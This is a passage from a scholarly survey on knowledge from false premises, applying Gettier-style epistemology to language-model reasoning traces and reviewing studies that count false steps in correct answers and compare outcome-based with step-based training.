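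Schnee (2015), in *There Is No Knowledge from Falsehood*, replies that knowledge can easily depend on a false belief in this way without being based on it. Someone who sets off for a baseball game that isn't happening may discover a new restaurant on the way. Without the false belief they would never have learned about the restaurant, but the belief is not part of their evidence that it exists. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* sets out a different objection from Luzzi, that Fitelson assumes without justification that nobody can gain knowledge by inference from a belief that is true by luck. If that assumption is wrong, Fitelson might have known that he wasn't late even after reading the stuck clock, in which case his knowledge would not depend on the falsehood.

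### Whether a nearby truth does the work

Ball and Blome-Tillmann agree that Warfield knows he has enough handouts, but they deny that this knowledge comes from the falsehood. They think his count gives him an explicit belief that there are 53 people in the room and a tacit belief that there are about 53. He bases his conclusion on the tacit belief, which is true and which he knows, and the explicit belief is a by-product. They call this knowledge despite falsehood, as opposed to knowledge from falsehood.

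They imagine that someone who has counted the room fifteen times tells Warfield that there are certainly not 53 people in it. He wouldn't start worrying about whether he has enough handouts. So, they argue, his belief that he has enough can't depend on his belief that there are exactly 53 people.

They contrast this with the case of Bill, who wonders whether to pack a winter coat for Toronto in March. He finds that the average low is −5 degrees Celsius and tries to convert this to Fahrenheit. He misremembers the formula and mistypes the numbers, gets 18 degrees, and correctly concludes that he needs the coat. If he had typed the numbers correctly into his wrong formula, he would have got 49 degrees and left the coat at home. Bill does rely on the false number, and Ball and Blome-Tillmann deny that he knows he needs the coat.

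The conversion that Ball and Blome-Tillmann present as correct in this example is also wrong. They give 15 degrees Fahrenheit, but −5 degrees Celsius is 23 degrees Fahrenheit. This false step does not affect their argument, because Bill needs a coat at either temperature.

The pens trace resembles Bill's calculation more than Warfield's count because its answer depends on both of its errors. Correcting only one of them gives 28 or 32 usable pens instead of 30.

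Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, makes the role of the nearby truth more precise. In another of Warfield's cases, a man named Ted looks at a watch that he trusts completely. It reads 2:58, although the time is 2:56, and he concludes that he isn't late for a 7 o'clock meeting. To make the watch his only evidence about the time, Montminy supposes that Ted has just woken up indoors from a nap of unknown length. Ted can then reach his conclusion by two routes:

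- The watch reads 2:58 and is exactly accurate, so it is exactly 2:58, so he isn't late.
- The watch reads 2:58, and if it isn't exactly accurate it is at least close, so it is about 3 o'clock, so he isn't late.

Reasoning by way of "about 3 o'clock" involves no false belief about the time, but it works only if Ted has good reason to think that his watch, when wrong, is only slightly off. Without that belief, learning that it is not exactly 2:58 would leave him with no idea of the time. Montminy concludes that Ted knows he isn't late only if he has this extra belief, and in that case he doesn't need the false belief that it is exactly 2:58.

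Montminy also separates how a belief arose from what makes it knowledge. The odds may lead a man to believe that his lottery ticket lost. When he later hears the result, his belief becomes knowledge. Similarly, Ted may have reached his conclusion through "exactly 2:58" while "about 3 o'clock" sustains it.

Warfield anticipated a defence like this and thought it would count Gettier cases as knowledge. Suppose a man mistakes a toy for a dog and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. There is one, but it is a squirrel he can't see. His false belief entails the truth that there is a dog or a squirrel in the yard, and that truth supports his conclusion. Both replies to Warfield rely on the fact that the man doesn't know there is a dog or a squirrel there, whereas Ted knows it is about 3 o'clock. This gives the right verdicts, but it takes for granted which nearby truths the person knows,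 so it doesn't explain what distinguishes the two kinds of case.

Luzzi also objects that if exactly 53 people had come to the talk, we would naturally say that Warfield's knowledge rests on his belief that there are 53. It seems strange that one fewer person in the room should change what his reasoning rests on when his thinking is the same. The defender's best answer is probably that Warfield's rough belief about the number supports his knowledge in both situations, since he would be just as confident of having enough handouts if someone cast doubt on a correct count.

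### Denying the knowledge, or moving it to the method

Schnee applies the defence from nearby truths to some cases and questions whether the others involve knowledge. In one example, Ellie's favourite show runs from six to seven. Her watch reads 6:30, the time is 6:32, and she concludes that the show is on. If she also believes that it is about 6:30, that true belief explains her knowledge. Advocates of knowledge from falsehood must therefore stipulate that she forms only exact beliefs from her watch. Schnee argues that we then have no good reason to think she knows the show is on.

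Ellie might have a reason for ignoring approximate times. Perhaps she knows that her watch is rarely wrong, but is usually out by an hour or more when it is. Then she is lucky that it is out by only two minutes today. If she has no such reason, Schnee asks what she would do when the watch reads 6:59. If she concludes that the show is still on, she is wrong, because it is 7:01, and her method was always likely to fail near the hour. If she hesitates, she is allowing for a margin of error, so she has an approximate belief after all.

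Schnee admits that this argument isn't conclusive and relies partly on the claim that defenders of knowledge from falsehood have the burden of proof. Lee (2020), in *Reconsidering the Alleged Cases of Knowledge from Falsehood*, also argues that the inferences in these cases can't turn their conclusions into knowledge.

A problem for every account that relies on tacit beliefs is that people may not have them. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, think it unclear whether the belief "about 53" exists, and whether anyone relies on it if it does. They replace it with knowledge about the act of counting:

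1. The result of my count is 53.
2. My margin of error for a count like this is about plus or minus 5.
3. So there are fewer than 100 people in the room.

Both premises are true. The first is about what the count produced, and the second is about how far off such counts can be. Someone who doesn't know the second premise doesn't know the conclusion. Hofmann and Kohl think good scientists treat instruments the same way, reading a measurement as a result with limited resolution rather than as the fact itself.

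The account suits counting and measuring better than Klein's other cases. For the child who expects presents from Santa, Hofmann and Kohl have to rely on the nearby truth that presents appeared in previous years, which is a good reason to expect them again. They are also unsure about a count that misses by more than its margin. Suppose 70 people are in the room and Warfield still counts 53. He has enough handouts, but if "plus or minus 5" guarantees that the true number lies between 48 and 58, his second premise is no longer true.

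There are two lines of argument that counter-closure fails anyway. *Knowledge from Blindspots* looks for cases where no nearby truth is available. A blindspot is a claim that could be true but that a particular person could never know. For Smith, one example is "it is raining and Smith doesn't believe it". The paper argues that people can gain knowledge by inference from a false premise of this kind, and that the premise is then essential to the inference.

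The other line of argument draws on a dispute about justification. Internalists hold that a belief's justification depends on the reasons in the person's mind, while externalists hold that it depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief. In *Knowledge from Falsehoods Reconsidered*, Baggio rejects both counter-closure and the usual internalist case against it. That case assumes that evidence for a claim supports whatever follows from the claim. Ted's evidence that it is exactly 2:58 would then also support the claim that either it is exactly 2:58 or all his rough estimates are unreliable. If he learned that it isn't exactly 2:58, it would follow that all his rough estimates are unreliable, and he couldn't use "about 3 o'clock" to support his conclusion.

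The natural reply is that Ted's only reason to believe the either-or claim was that he thought it was 2:58, so he should give up both. Baggio answers that this reply relies on a principle much like counter-closure and would also remove the support for the rough estimate. That answer seems weak if the watch's reading directly supports the rough estimate.

On Baggio's externalist alternative, a belief that is off by a minute or two is still a dependable starting point for further reasoning. A person who can infer "about 2:58" from "exactly 2:58" can reliably reach the conclusion. Their reasoning passes through the false belief, so counter-closure fails. A small child who couldn't make that inference wouldn't know whether they were late.

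Baggio and the defenders of counter-closure disagree about where the knowledge comes from, but they set similar requirements for the person who has it. That person must have some idea of how inaccurate the false premise might be, or at least be able to weaken it to a claim that is true.

### What separates the handout case from Gettier's

If some false premises lead to knowledge and others don't, something should explain the difference. Bernecker calls this the false lemma problem and thinks any theory of knowledge has to solve it.

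The size of the error isn't enough to explain the difference, even though 53 is close to 52 and Jones's Ford is imaginary. Bernecker shows this by adapting another of Gettier's cases. Smith counts ten coins in Jones's pocket and hears that Jones will get a job they have both applied for. He infers that whoever is hired is carrying between nine and eleven coins. Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have nine coins. His count is only one away from the number that makes his conclusion true, but he doesn't know the conclusion.

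A margin of error works better here than closeness because a margin applies to a particular measurement. Smith's margin covers how far his count might differ from the number of coins in Jones's pocket, not from the number in his own.

Another candidate is the reliability of the method. On what philosophers call a safety account, a false premise can lead to knowledge if the same reasoning could not easily have led to a false conclusion. Careful counting in a room of about 50 people will hardly ever lead to a wrong conclusion about whether 100 handouts are enough. But Smith's reasoning about Jones's Ford would have led to a false conclusion if Brown had been anywhere but Barcelona.

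Mathematics needs a stricter version, because the belief that 8,051 is not prime could never have been false. The usual remedy is to ask whether the method also gives true beliefs about similar claims. This rules out the person who overlooks remainders, since they would wrongly conclude that 71 is not prime. But applying this test requires deciding which claims are similar and how broadly to describe the method. A method described as "dividing by 7" is reliable for most adults, but it is unreliable if the description adds "and ignoring a remainder of 1". Epistemologists call the choice of description the generality problem, and Bernecker notes that it affects every major theory of knowledge.

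Peter Baumann proposed in 2020 that a person can know a conclusion reached through a false step only if they also had a less precise method that would have led to the same conclusion. Warfield could have glanced around the room and estimated that it held far fewer than 100 people. Bernecker objects that someone in a Gettier case can have such a method too. Suppose a colleague pretends to own a Ford, and Smith infers that somebody in the office owns one. Somebody else there does. Smith could have reached the same conclusion by noticing Fords in the company car park, but he still wouldn't know that it was true.

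Montminy's question, whether the person would still have good reason for the conclusion after learning only that the premise is false, sorts these examples better than closeness does. It also gives different results from the easier exercise of putting the truth in place of the falsehood:

| False step | If the truth replaces it | If the person learns only that it is false | Does the person know the conclusion? |
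|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 53 people here" | 52 people, so the handouts are enough | The handouts are still enough | Yes, on most accounts |
| "It is exactly 6:30" (Ellie, whose watch errs by hours) | 6:32, so the show is on | She has no idea of the time | No, according to Schnee |
| "It will be 18 degrees" (Bill) | 23 degrees, so he needs the coat | He has to calculate again | No |
| "Jones owns a Ford" | Nothing supports the conclusion | Nothing supports the conclusion | No |
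| "3 times 12 is 38" | 28 usable pens | There is no total to subtract from | No |

Replacing the false step with the truth makes Ellie and Bill look as well placed as Warfield. It tests whether the corrected argument works, but not whether the person was in a position to rely on the original one. If an annotator corrects a false step and the answer still follows, the error was harmless to the argument. This helps in sorting the errors in real traces, but it doesn't show that someone who believed the original step knew the answer.

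Even a good backup reason doesn't help unless the person's belief depends on it. Schnee imagines a man who mistakes a statue for a dog and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. The man also knows there is a squirrel in the yard, but for some reason he doesn't base his conclusion on it. Schnee thinks the man doesn't know there is an animal in the yard. Epistemologists call the missing connection the basing relation. A person bases a belief on a reason if they hold the belief because of that reason. In a much-discussed example from Keith Lehrer, a lawyer has good evidence that his client is innocent but believes it only because of his tarot cards. Lehrer thought the belief was justified, but many philosophers disagree.

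These verdicts rely on assumptions about ordinary people. Readers assume that Warfield's count could be off by one or two but not by fifty, and that he assumes this too. Ball and Blome-Tillmann find it hard to imagine someone who believes that it is exactly 2:56 without also believing that it is approximately 2:56. They suggest that an artificial intelligence with explicitly encoded beliefs might be an exception, and say that such a subject wouldn't know the conclusion. The line "there are 53 people" in a trace includes no margin of error, and a reader who assumes one based on how people count may be wrong about the model.

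### Luck and reasons in a language model

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the ideas of epistemic luck and basing to language models. In his experiments, a model worked in a loop. In each round it read measurements, proposed a cause for them, chose one change to make, and received the new measurements. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and he used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check.

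One task was to make ten small programs run faster by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. The model could choose from 12 changes and received only indirect signs of what the hardware was doing, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The other task was to tune the training of a small image-recognition network. The model could choose from 24 changes and received the network's error directly.

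Chacón Sartori scored actions and explanations separately. An action succeeded if it improved the result. An explanation was "grounded" if the measurements changed as expected from the stated cause. On the compiler task, 72% of actions succeeded and 41% of explanations were grounded, a gap of +31 percentage points. On the tuning task, the figures were 60% and 90%, a gap of −30 points. The difference between the two gaps is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91.

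If both rates cover the same rounds, at least 31% of the compiler rounds combined a successful action with a failed explanation. In one example, the model proposed to speed up a program by reducing the number of times the processor had to look beyond its fast memory. The program got faster, but that number stayed flat. Chacón Sartori compares this to a Gettier case, because the action worked for a reason other than the stated one. In one round of the tuning task, by contrast, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error on held-out data from 0.77 to 1.17.

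The compiler example is a weak illustration because the best speed-up was only 1.3%. The scores are also rough, since a correct explanation fails if the effect is too small to measure, and a wrong one succeeds if the predicted change happens by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points, which is too little to eliminate either gap. But in an appendix on how much history the model should see, average action success is 33% at best, far below 72%, so the compiler result may depend heavily on the set-up.

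The success rates don't establish his conclusion that the models lack a proper basing relation between explanation and action. A mechanic who diagnoses a fault correctly and then chooses the wrong repair has still acted because of the diagnosis. If the model chose a compiler hint because of its false theory about memory, the action did rest on the explanation and succeeded by luck, as in Smith's case. If it chose the hint for some other reason and wrote the theory to fit, the basing relation is missing. Both possibilities would produce the same scores, so telling them apart requires changing the explanation and checking whether the action changes too.

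Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can't show how common the pattern is. He replies that he is challenging the universal assumption that coherent explanations are a sign of contact with the facts, and that counterexamples are enough to refute it. That is fair, but it doesn't support his stronger suggestion that the gap reverses because the model can observe more in one task than in the other. Having only two tasks is a serious limit here, because they also differ in the number of possible changes and in how much reliable advice about each was probably in the model's training data. He didn't vary what the model could observe while keeping the task the same, and he says that the results don't prove causation.

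A more basic objection is that knowledge requires belief, and a language model may not have beliefs. If so, it can't be in Smith's position or Warfield's. Chacón Sartori replies that he uses these terms functionally. An explanation is grounded if the cause it names matches the measured changes, and anyone can check this without deciding whether the model has a mind. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he thinks it is legitimate to describe a system as having beliefs and reasons when this helps predict what it does. On his view, the finding that success and a grounded explanation do not always occur together is informative whether the terms apply literally or only "as if".

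The reply works well for grounding, which concerns the match between a text and some measurements. It is harder to apply to basing, which concerns what led to what inside the model. Researchers can still test for this dependence without settling whether the model believes anything. The objection doesn't arise for people who read a trace, because they do have beliefs. Someone who thinks that 30 pens are usable solely because they followed the pens trace has a true belief but not knowledge, whatever happened inside the model that wrote the trace.

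## How often correct answers contain false steps

To find out how often correct answers contain false steps, people have to read the traces. In an early count from 2022, the researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting read 50 correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and found only one that was right by chance. They warned that this would happen more often on tasks with few possible answers.

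Later, larger studies of harder problems found false steps in 16% to about 50% of correct answers. Much of this spread comes from teams defining errors differently.

### Errors in 24 of 154 correct physics solutions

The most useful recent count comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who started with the 228 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and kept 79 that had no images, had an exact answer, required several steps of reasoning and were well posed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution to every question. Of the 237 resulting traces, 154 reached the correct answer.

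Annotators looked for the first step that contained a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. A false claim counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it, and even if another error affected the answer more. In the team's training example, the label goes to step 2, which has a body falling from a height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer.

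Physicists read 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all 237, and GPT-5.5 challenged its labels. After replying to the challenges and seeing GPT-5.5's independent annotation, Claude gave a final verdict. The lead author then settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without seeing which side had proposed which label.

The final labels mark an error in 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers, or 16%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 22%, and the range is probably wider because the three solutions to each question aren't independent. The count may also be too low, because the people and models who set the labels could see the reference answer, and the team thinks this may have made subtle errors in these solutions easier to miss.

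### What the 24 errors did to the argument

The team sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution.

Eight were in a line of reasoning that the model was only exploring, or the model corrected them before its conclusion. In one of these traces, the model claimed that a matrix from quantum theory has rank one. Several steps later it worked out that the matrix is the identity in *d* dimensions, which has rank *d*, and then derived the correct bound.

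Seven were extra claims that the answer didn't need. For example, one question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it has passed through a slab whose properties change over time. The model treated the transmitted wave as having a single fixed wavelength, but the slab's boundary fixes the frequency instead. This mistake changes the description of the wave's phase but not the amplitude.

Another seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't change the answer. In one, the model put the same unwanted factor into two quantities and then multiplied them. The square of that factor is 1, so it disappeared from the result.

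In the remaining two traces, the argument for the answer itself failed. One question was about how a mathematical model of a violin changes when a player puts a mute on the bridge. Part of the answer was whether the last member of the group (μ, *a*₂, *f*₂) goes up or down. The last member is *f*₂, a resonance frequency, but the reasoning in the trace was that *a*₂, an amplitude, decreases, so the answer given was "down". The answer was correct only because the mute's added mass also lowers *f*₂.

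The other question came from Kaluza-Klein theory, in which space has extra dimensions and one particle appears as a series of states. The task was to count the eigenvalues, the numbers that characterise these states, below 14. The model argued from a symmetry that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, and it used a wrong frequency in its calculation. The two eigenvalues it took to be equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its total of three, made up of zero and these two, was correct. If the limit had been 11.8, the correct total would have been two, which the model could not have reached by counting non-zero eigenvalues in pairs.

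These results greatly weaken the claim that a false step undermines the answer. Only 2 of the 154 correct answers (1.3%) lacked a valid supporting argument on the team's classification. How strongly a correct answer supports the reasoning also depends on what counts as unsound. If any false claim makes a trace unsound, 107 traces were unsound and 24 of them reached the correct answer, which gives the earlier figure of 0.22 for *g*. If a trace is unsound only when its argument fails to support the answer, 85 were unsound and 2 of them reached the correct answer, so *g* falls to about 0.02. A correct answer then multiplies the odds of an adequate argument by more than 40, instead of by about 4.

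The calculation errors that left the answer unchanged are harder to classify. The trace with the unwanted factor relies on two false intermediate results, just as the pens trace relies on 38 and 8. The factor is bound to cancel when the two quantities are multiplied, whereas the errors in the pens trace cancel only because both happen to be 2. Even so, someone who believed either trace would have reached the answer through false steps. If all seven errors count as failures of the argument, the total rises from 2 to 9 of the 154 correct answers, or 6%.

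The eight exploratory or corrected errors depend on a rule that annotators often disagreed about. Leaving them out would lower the overall rate from 16% to 10%. The supplementary errors matter more to a student reading the solution than this classification suggests, because a false remark about a wave's phase is misleading even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

### Six kinds of flawed solution in competition mathematics

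Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, asked why models reach correct answers through bad reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewarding it only for correct final answers, then had it solve problems from AIME and AMC, two American school competitions, and from two larger collections, MATH and OlympiadBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated an initial set of error types, and four PhD students tested and refined it by reading the solutions.

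| Type of flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Checks that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then says that it always is |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 | Gets *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not 0 |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true |
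| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Miracle step | 21 | Solves an equation to get *x* = −827, then writes the correct value, *x* = 73 |

One solution can have several of these flaws. In an example that the team prints in full, the model must find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it writes down the correct pair without deriving it, which is a miracle step. It checks the pair only for *n* = 1 but states that the pair works for every *n*. While arguing that no other pair works, it makes a calculation error that does not affect the answer.

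In 73 of the 131 cases, the flaw is a generalisation from a few examples, a neglected precondition or an unverified assumption. The statement in such cases is typically true but unjustified. Yeadon and colleagues would not count most of these flaws as errors.

To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer and recorded its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the collection. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems whose solutions had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions had other kinds of flaw.

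The model may therefore have had some access to the answer before it wrote any steps, and jumped to it when the derivation failed. Mang and colleagues think it had probably memorised some answers from its training data. They note that the link is only a correlation, and that easy problems or good rules of thumb could also contribute.

Their paper also includes human judgements of 859 solutions with correct answers, some from this model and some from a version trained with rewards for sound working. People found flaws in 304 of them, or 35%. The rate was 14% for problems from MATH, 41% for AIME, 45% for AMC and 53% for OlympiadBench. It was 38% for the model trained only on answers and 33% for the other version.

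The kinds of flaw changed more between the two versions. According to an automatic judge, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The team attributes the rise to the second version writing out more of its working, which gives it more chances to make small mistakes.

Larger models had the same problem. The team chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never through sound reasoning. People found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

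The questions were chosen because they have tempting shortcuts, so these rates are not typical. One question involves two rectangles with four of their corners on a single line, and every model overlooked that the corners could lie in different orders. The shortness of o4-mini's solutions may also have affected its rate, since annotators sometimes found them too brief to assess.

### Olympiad solutions and a doubtful figure about training data

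Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, report a still higher rate. They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with final answers. Both models were trained with rewards for correct answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning with access to the official solutions, and a different annotator carried out each of the three rounds of review. They counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, with no gaps or unjustified conclusions.

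The models answered 117 of the problems correctly, but only 58 of those solutions, about half, were sound. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers but no sound solutions. Solvers can often guess the answer to such a problem from small cases, and the hard part is proving it. Guessing was the main error in 34% of the dataset's flawed solutions, and logical fallacies were the main error in 60%.

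By this standard, 88 of the 146 solutions were unsound, and 59 of those still reached the correct answer. That makes *g* about 0.67, three times the figure for physics when every false claim counts. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that the reasoning is sound by only 1.5. Much of this is due to the strict definition, which counts a solution with the right strategy and one unproved step as unsound, even though such a solution is still very likely to reach the correct answer.

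Guo and colleagues also warn that flawed reasoning is entering the data used to train new models. They write that 57.7% of the traces they sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a large training dataset, contain flaws. However, their own table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers from that source with *sound* reasoning. If the table is right, 22 of the 52 correct answers (42%) had flawed reasoning, which would still be a lot for data that had passed an answer check.

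### Facts and inferences in questions about the world

Outside mathematics, a step often depends on a fact that the annotator has to look up. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues therefore judged facts and inferences separately in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024). Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 answers by three older models to questions about general knowledge, sport and rough numerical estimates.

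Annotators first mark whether a step is relevant to the question. They then mark whether it introduces a fact, draws an inference from earlier steps, or does both. For a fact, they read up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and record whether the text fully supports, partly supports or contradicts the claim, or does none of these. For an inference, they assume the stated facts are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows.

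One of the paper's examples compares the populations of Texas and California. The trace lists 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and its conclusion is that Texas has more people. The Texas figure and the conclusion are both wrong, but the inference counts as correct because 39.53 is larger than 39.24. Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check sources and follow arguments as separate tasks, because the two require different kinds of attention.

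At least one fact lacked full support in 77% of the answers, while only 19% contained an incorrect inference. Nearly all steps (98.6%) were relevant.

Unsupported facts can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 steps for which the retrieved paragraphs gave no support and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. Some of the true ones needed a little more background knowledge, such as what the initials "ACM" stand for. REVEAL's rates also cover both right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often a correct answer contains an error.

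*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives very weak evidence of how often correct answers contain false steps. It covers questions that require a model to search for several documents and combine what it finds. Two annotators labelled 181 steps from 82 traces, and 59% of the steps had a "gap", meaning that the documents retrieved so far didn't support the step's claim. Only 13 of the traces ended in a correct answer, and the paper reports that 12 of these contained a gap.

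That figure of 12 comes from the team's automatic checker, not the annotators. The checker's published accuracy implies that it wrongly flags at least 40% of supported steps. Traces average just over two steps, so it would flag roughly two thirds of the traces even if none had a gap. It also flagged 56 of the 69 traces with wrong answers, a lower rate than for traces with correct answers. A trace can also have a gap without containing a false statement, as when the model's output includes a correct fact from its training but no document to support it.

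### Code, medicine and law

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) counts flawed arguments for correct conclusions about code. It uses 648 programming problems, each with a proposed solution that either worked or contained a bug. For each solution, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one argument that it worked and one that it didn't. Two people with programming experience then looked for logical inconsistencies, factual errors and misleading statements. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments for the correct verdict, or about half.

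This doesn't mean that half of GPT-4's own correct verdicts had bad reasons. The team got some of the arguments by asking GPT-4 for its opinion and others by telling it which side to defend. When even that failed, they asked it to imagine a potentially manipulative programmer. Arguments written on demand may well contain more errors than ones a model uses to reach its own verdict.

Recchia and colleagues also had clinicians and lawyers examine arguments sentence by sentence. In the arguments about surgery, at least two reviewers found fault with 598 of 2,383 sentences, or 25%. The figures were 39% for contract law and 36% for the law of evidence. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had each argued for both answers to every question, so half of the arguments defended the wrong one. The published totals combine both halves, so the share of flawed sentences in arguments for the correct answer could be much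 lower.

Another part of their study shows that even checking the answer can be unreliable in medicine. Two clinicians answered each of 319 multiple-choice medical exam questions and assessed GPT-4's reasoning on it. They could use the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 questions, neither chose the answer in the official key. The team couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or medical practice differed between Britain and the United States. If experts can't agree on the answer, they also can't reliably identify correct answers that rest on false steps.

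### How far annotators agree

In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six people read the same 18 traces and agreed much more on whether a trace contained an error than on where it was. Their agreement on the location was 43%, and it rose only to 64% when neighbouring steps counted as a match.

The pattern was similar in the main study, where the physicists and the models agreed on whether a trace contained an error for 79% of the traces that both had labelled. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The team found that either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first error.

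The 79% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a wrong answer makes it obvious that the trace probably contains an error. About a third of the traces had wrong answers. If the physicists and the models agreed on all of those, they must have disagreed on about a third of the traces with correct answers. In that extreme case, they disagreed on about twice as many traces with correct answers as were finally labeled as containing an error. The lead author also had to decide where the error was in 16 of the 24 traces that had a correct answer but contained an error.

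More detailed labels can be even less dependable. The pilot also asked annotators to rate each trace's coherence and identify the type of error. They gave the same coherence rating 92% of the time, so the rating carried almost no information. Three quarters of the error types fell into two categories. The team dropped both questions. These results are a reason for caution about the exact counts in Mang and colleagues' taxonomy, whose categories overlap. For example, if a model never rules out a division by 0, the error could be a neglected precondition or an unverified assumption.

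Agreement was moderate in the studies of general knowledge as well. REVEAL's annotators scored 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five people judged each step. The team set aside 224 answers in which at least one step had no label chosen by three or more people, so the published rates leave out the hardest cases.

For the programming arguments, Recchia and colleagues tested whether one annotator's description of the problem matched another's. The descriptions matched for 60% of the arguments for a wrong verdict, but only 26% of the flawed arguments for a correct one. This may be partly because an argument for a wrong verdict must contain an error that affects the verdict, while an argument for a correct verdict can have several small faults, and annotators may pick different ones.

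### Why the rates can't be combined

The studies that report a count for correct answers differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Correct answers examined | What counted as a flaw | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand check from 2022 | 50 in grade-school mathematics | Right by chance | 1 (2%) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 in physics | Any false claim, even if corrected or unused | 24 (16%) |
| Mang and colleagues | 859 in mathematics, mostly from competitions | Invalid, unjustified or coincidental reasoning | 304 (35%) |
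| Guo and colleagues | 117 in competition mathematics | Any step that is wrong or unjustified | 59 (50%) |
| Recchia and colleagues | 648 arguments about code | Any problem that annotators noticed | 323 (50%) |
| Ji and colleagues | 13 from document searches | A claim without support, according to an automatic checker | 12 (92%) |

This table does not show that physics solutions are sounder than mathematical ones. The physics study does not count missing justifications, which make up a large part of the flaws in the mathematics studies. It also used newer models. Its prompt asked for numbered steps with one operation each, which may have led the models to write out working they would otherwise have skipped.

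The definitions also differ in which errors they count, so they can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict. Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim that the model later corrects, but Mang and colleagues tell their automatic judge to ignore it. A trace that reads "1 + 1 = 3, wait, 1 + 1 = 2" therefore contains an error in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study but not under the judge's instructions. A correct pattern that the model never proves is an error under the judge's instructions but not in the physics study.

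The rate depends on who checks the solutions, even when the solutions and the list of flaws are the same. People found flaws in 304 of the 859 mathematics solutions (35%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 388 (45%). Gemini flagged nearly all of the solutions that people had marked as flawed, plus 93 that people had accepted. Mang and colleagues describe such false alarms as very few, but they make up almost a quarter of the solutions Gemini flagged.

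Adding up the results from physics and the two recent mathematics studies gives 387 flawed solutions out of 1,130, or 34%. This estimate is less precise than it looks because three quarters of the solutions come from Mang and colleagues, whose own figure depends on how many problems they took from each collection. Their figure would have been 14% if they had used only MATH and 53% if they had used only OlympiadBench.

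## Training on answers compared with training on steps

When developers reward a model only for its final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through false steps earns as much reward as a sound one. This training might still make the steps more accurate over time, because true steps usually lead to the right answer more often than false ones do. Researchers have been testing this since 2022 and have found that it works on some tasks and fails on others. Giving feedback on steps also has problems.

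### The first comparison, on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained several versions of one language model on GSM8K. The version that relied most on outcomes started from only five worked examples. It wrote many solutions to each problem, and the team trained it on the ones with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Other versions began by imitating the dataset's human-written solutions. The team counted this as process supervision because the model learned from every step.

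At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem. The team picked one by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model trained on answer labels or step labels. For some versions, the reward model had also supplied the reward during training.

The team reported two error rates. Answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with the right answer that have at least one incorrect step. To estimate trace error, annotators read solutions to 200 problems for each version.

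| What the model learned from | How the team picked a solution | Answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
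| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a reward model trained on steps | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on right answers produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, but many more false steps. The paper's main comparison is between the 12.4% in the third row and the 3.8% in the last.

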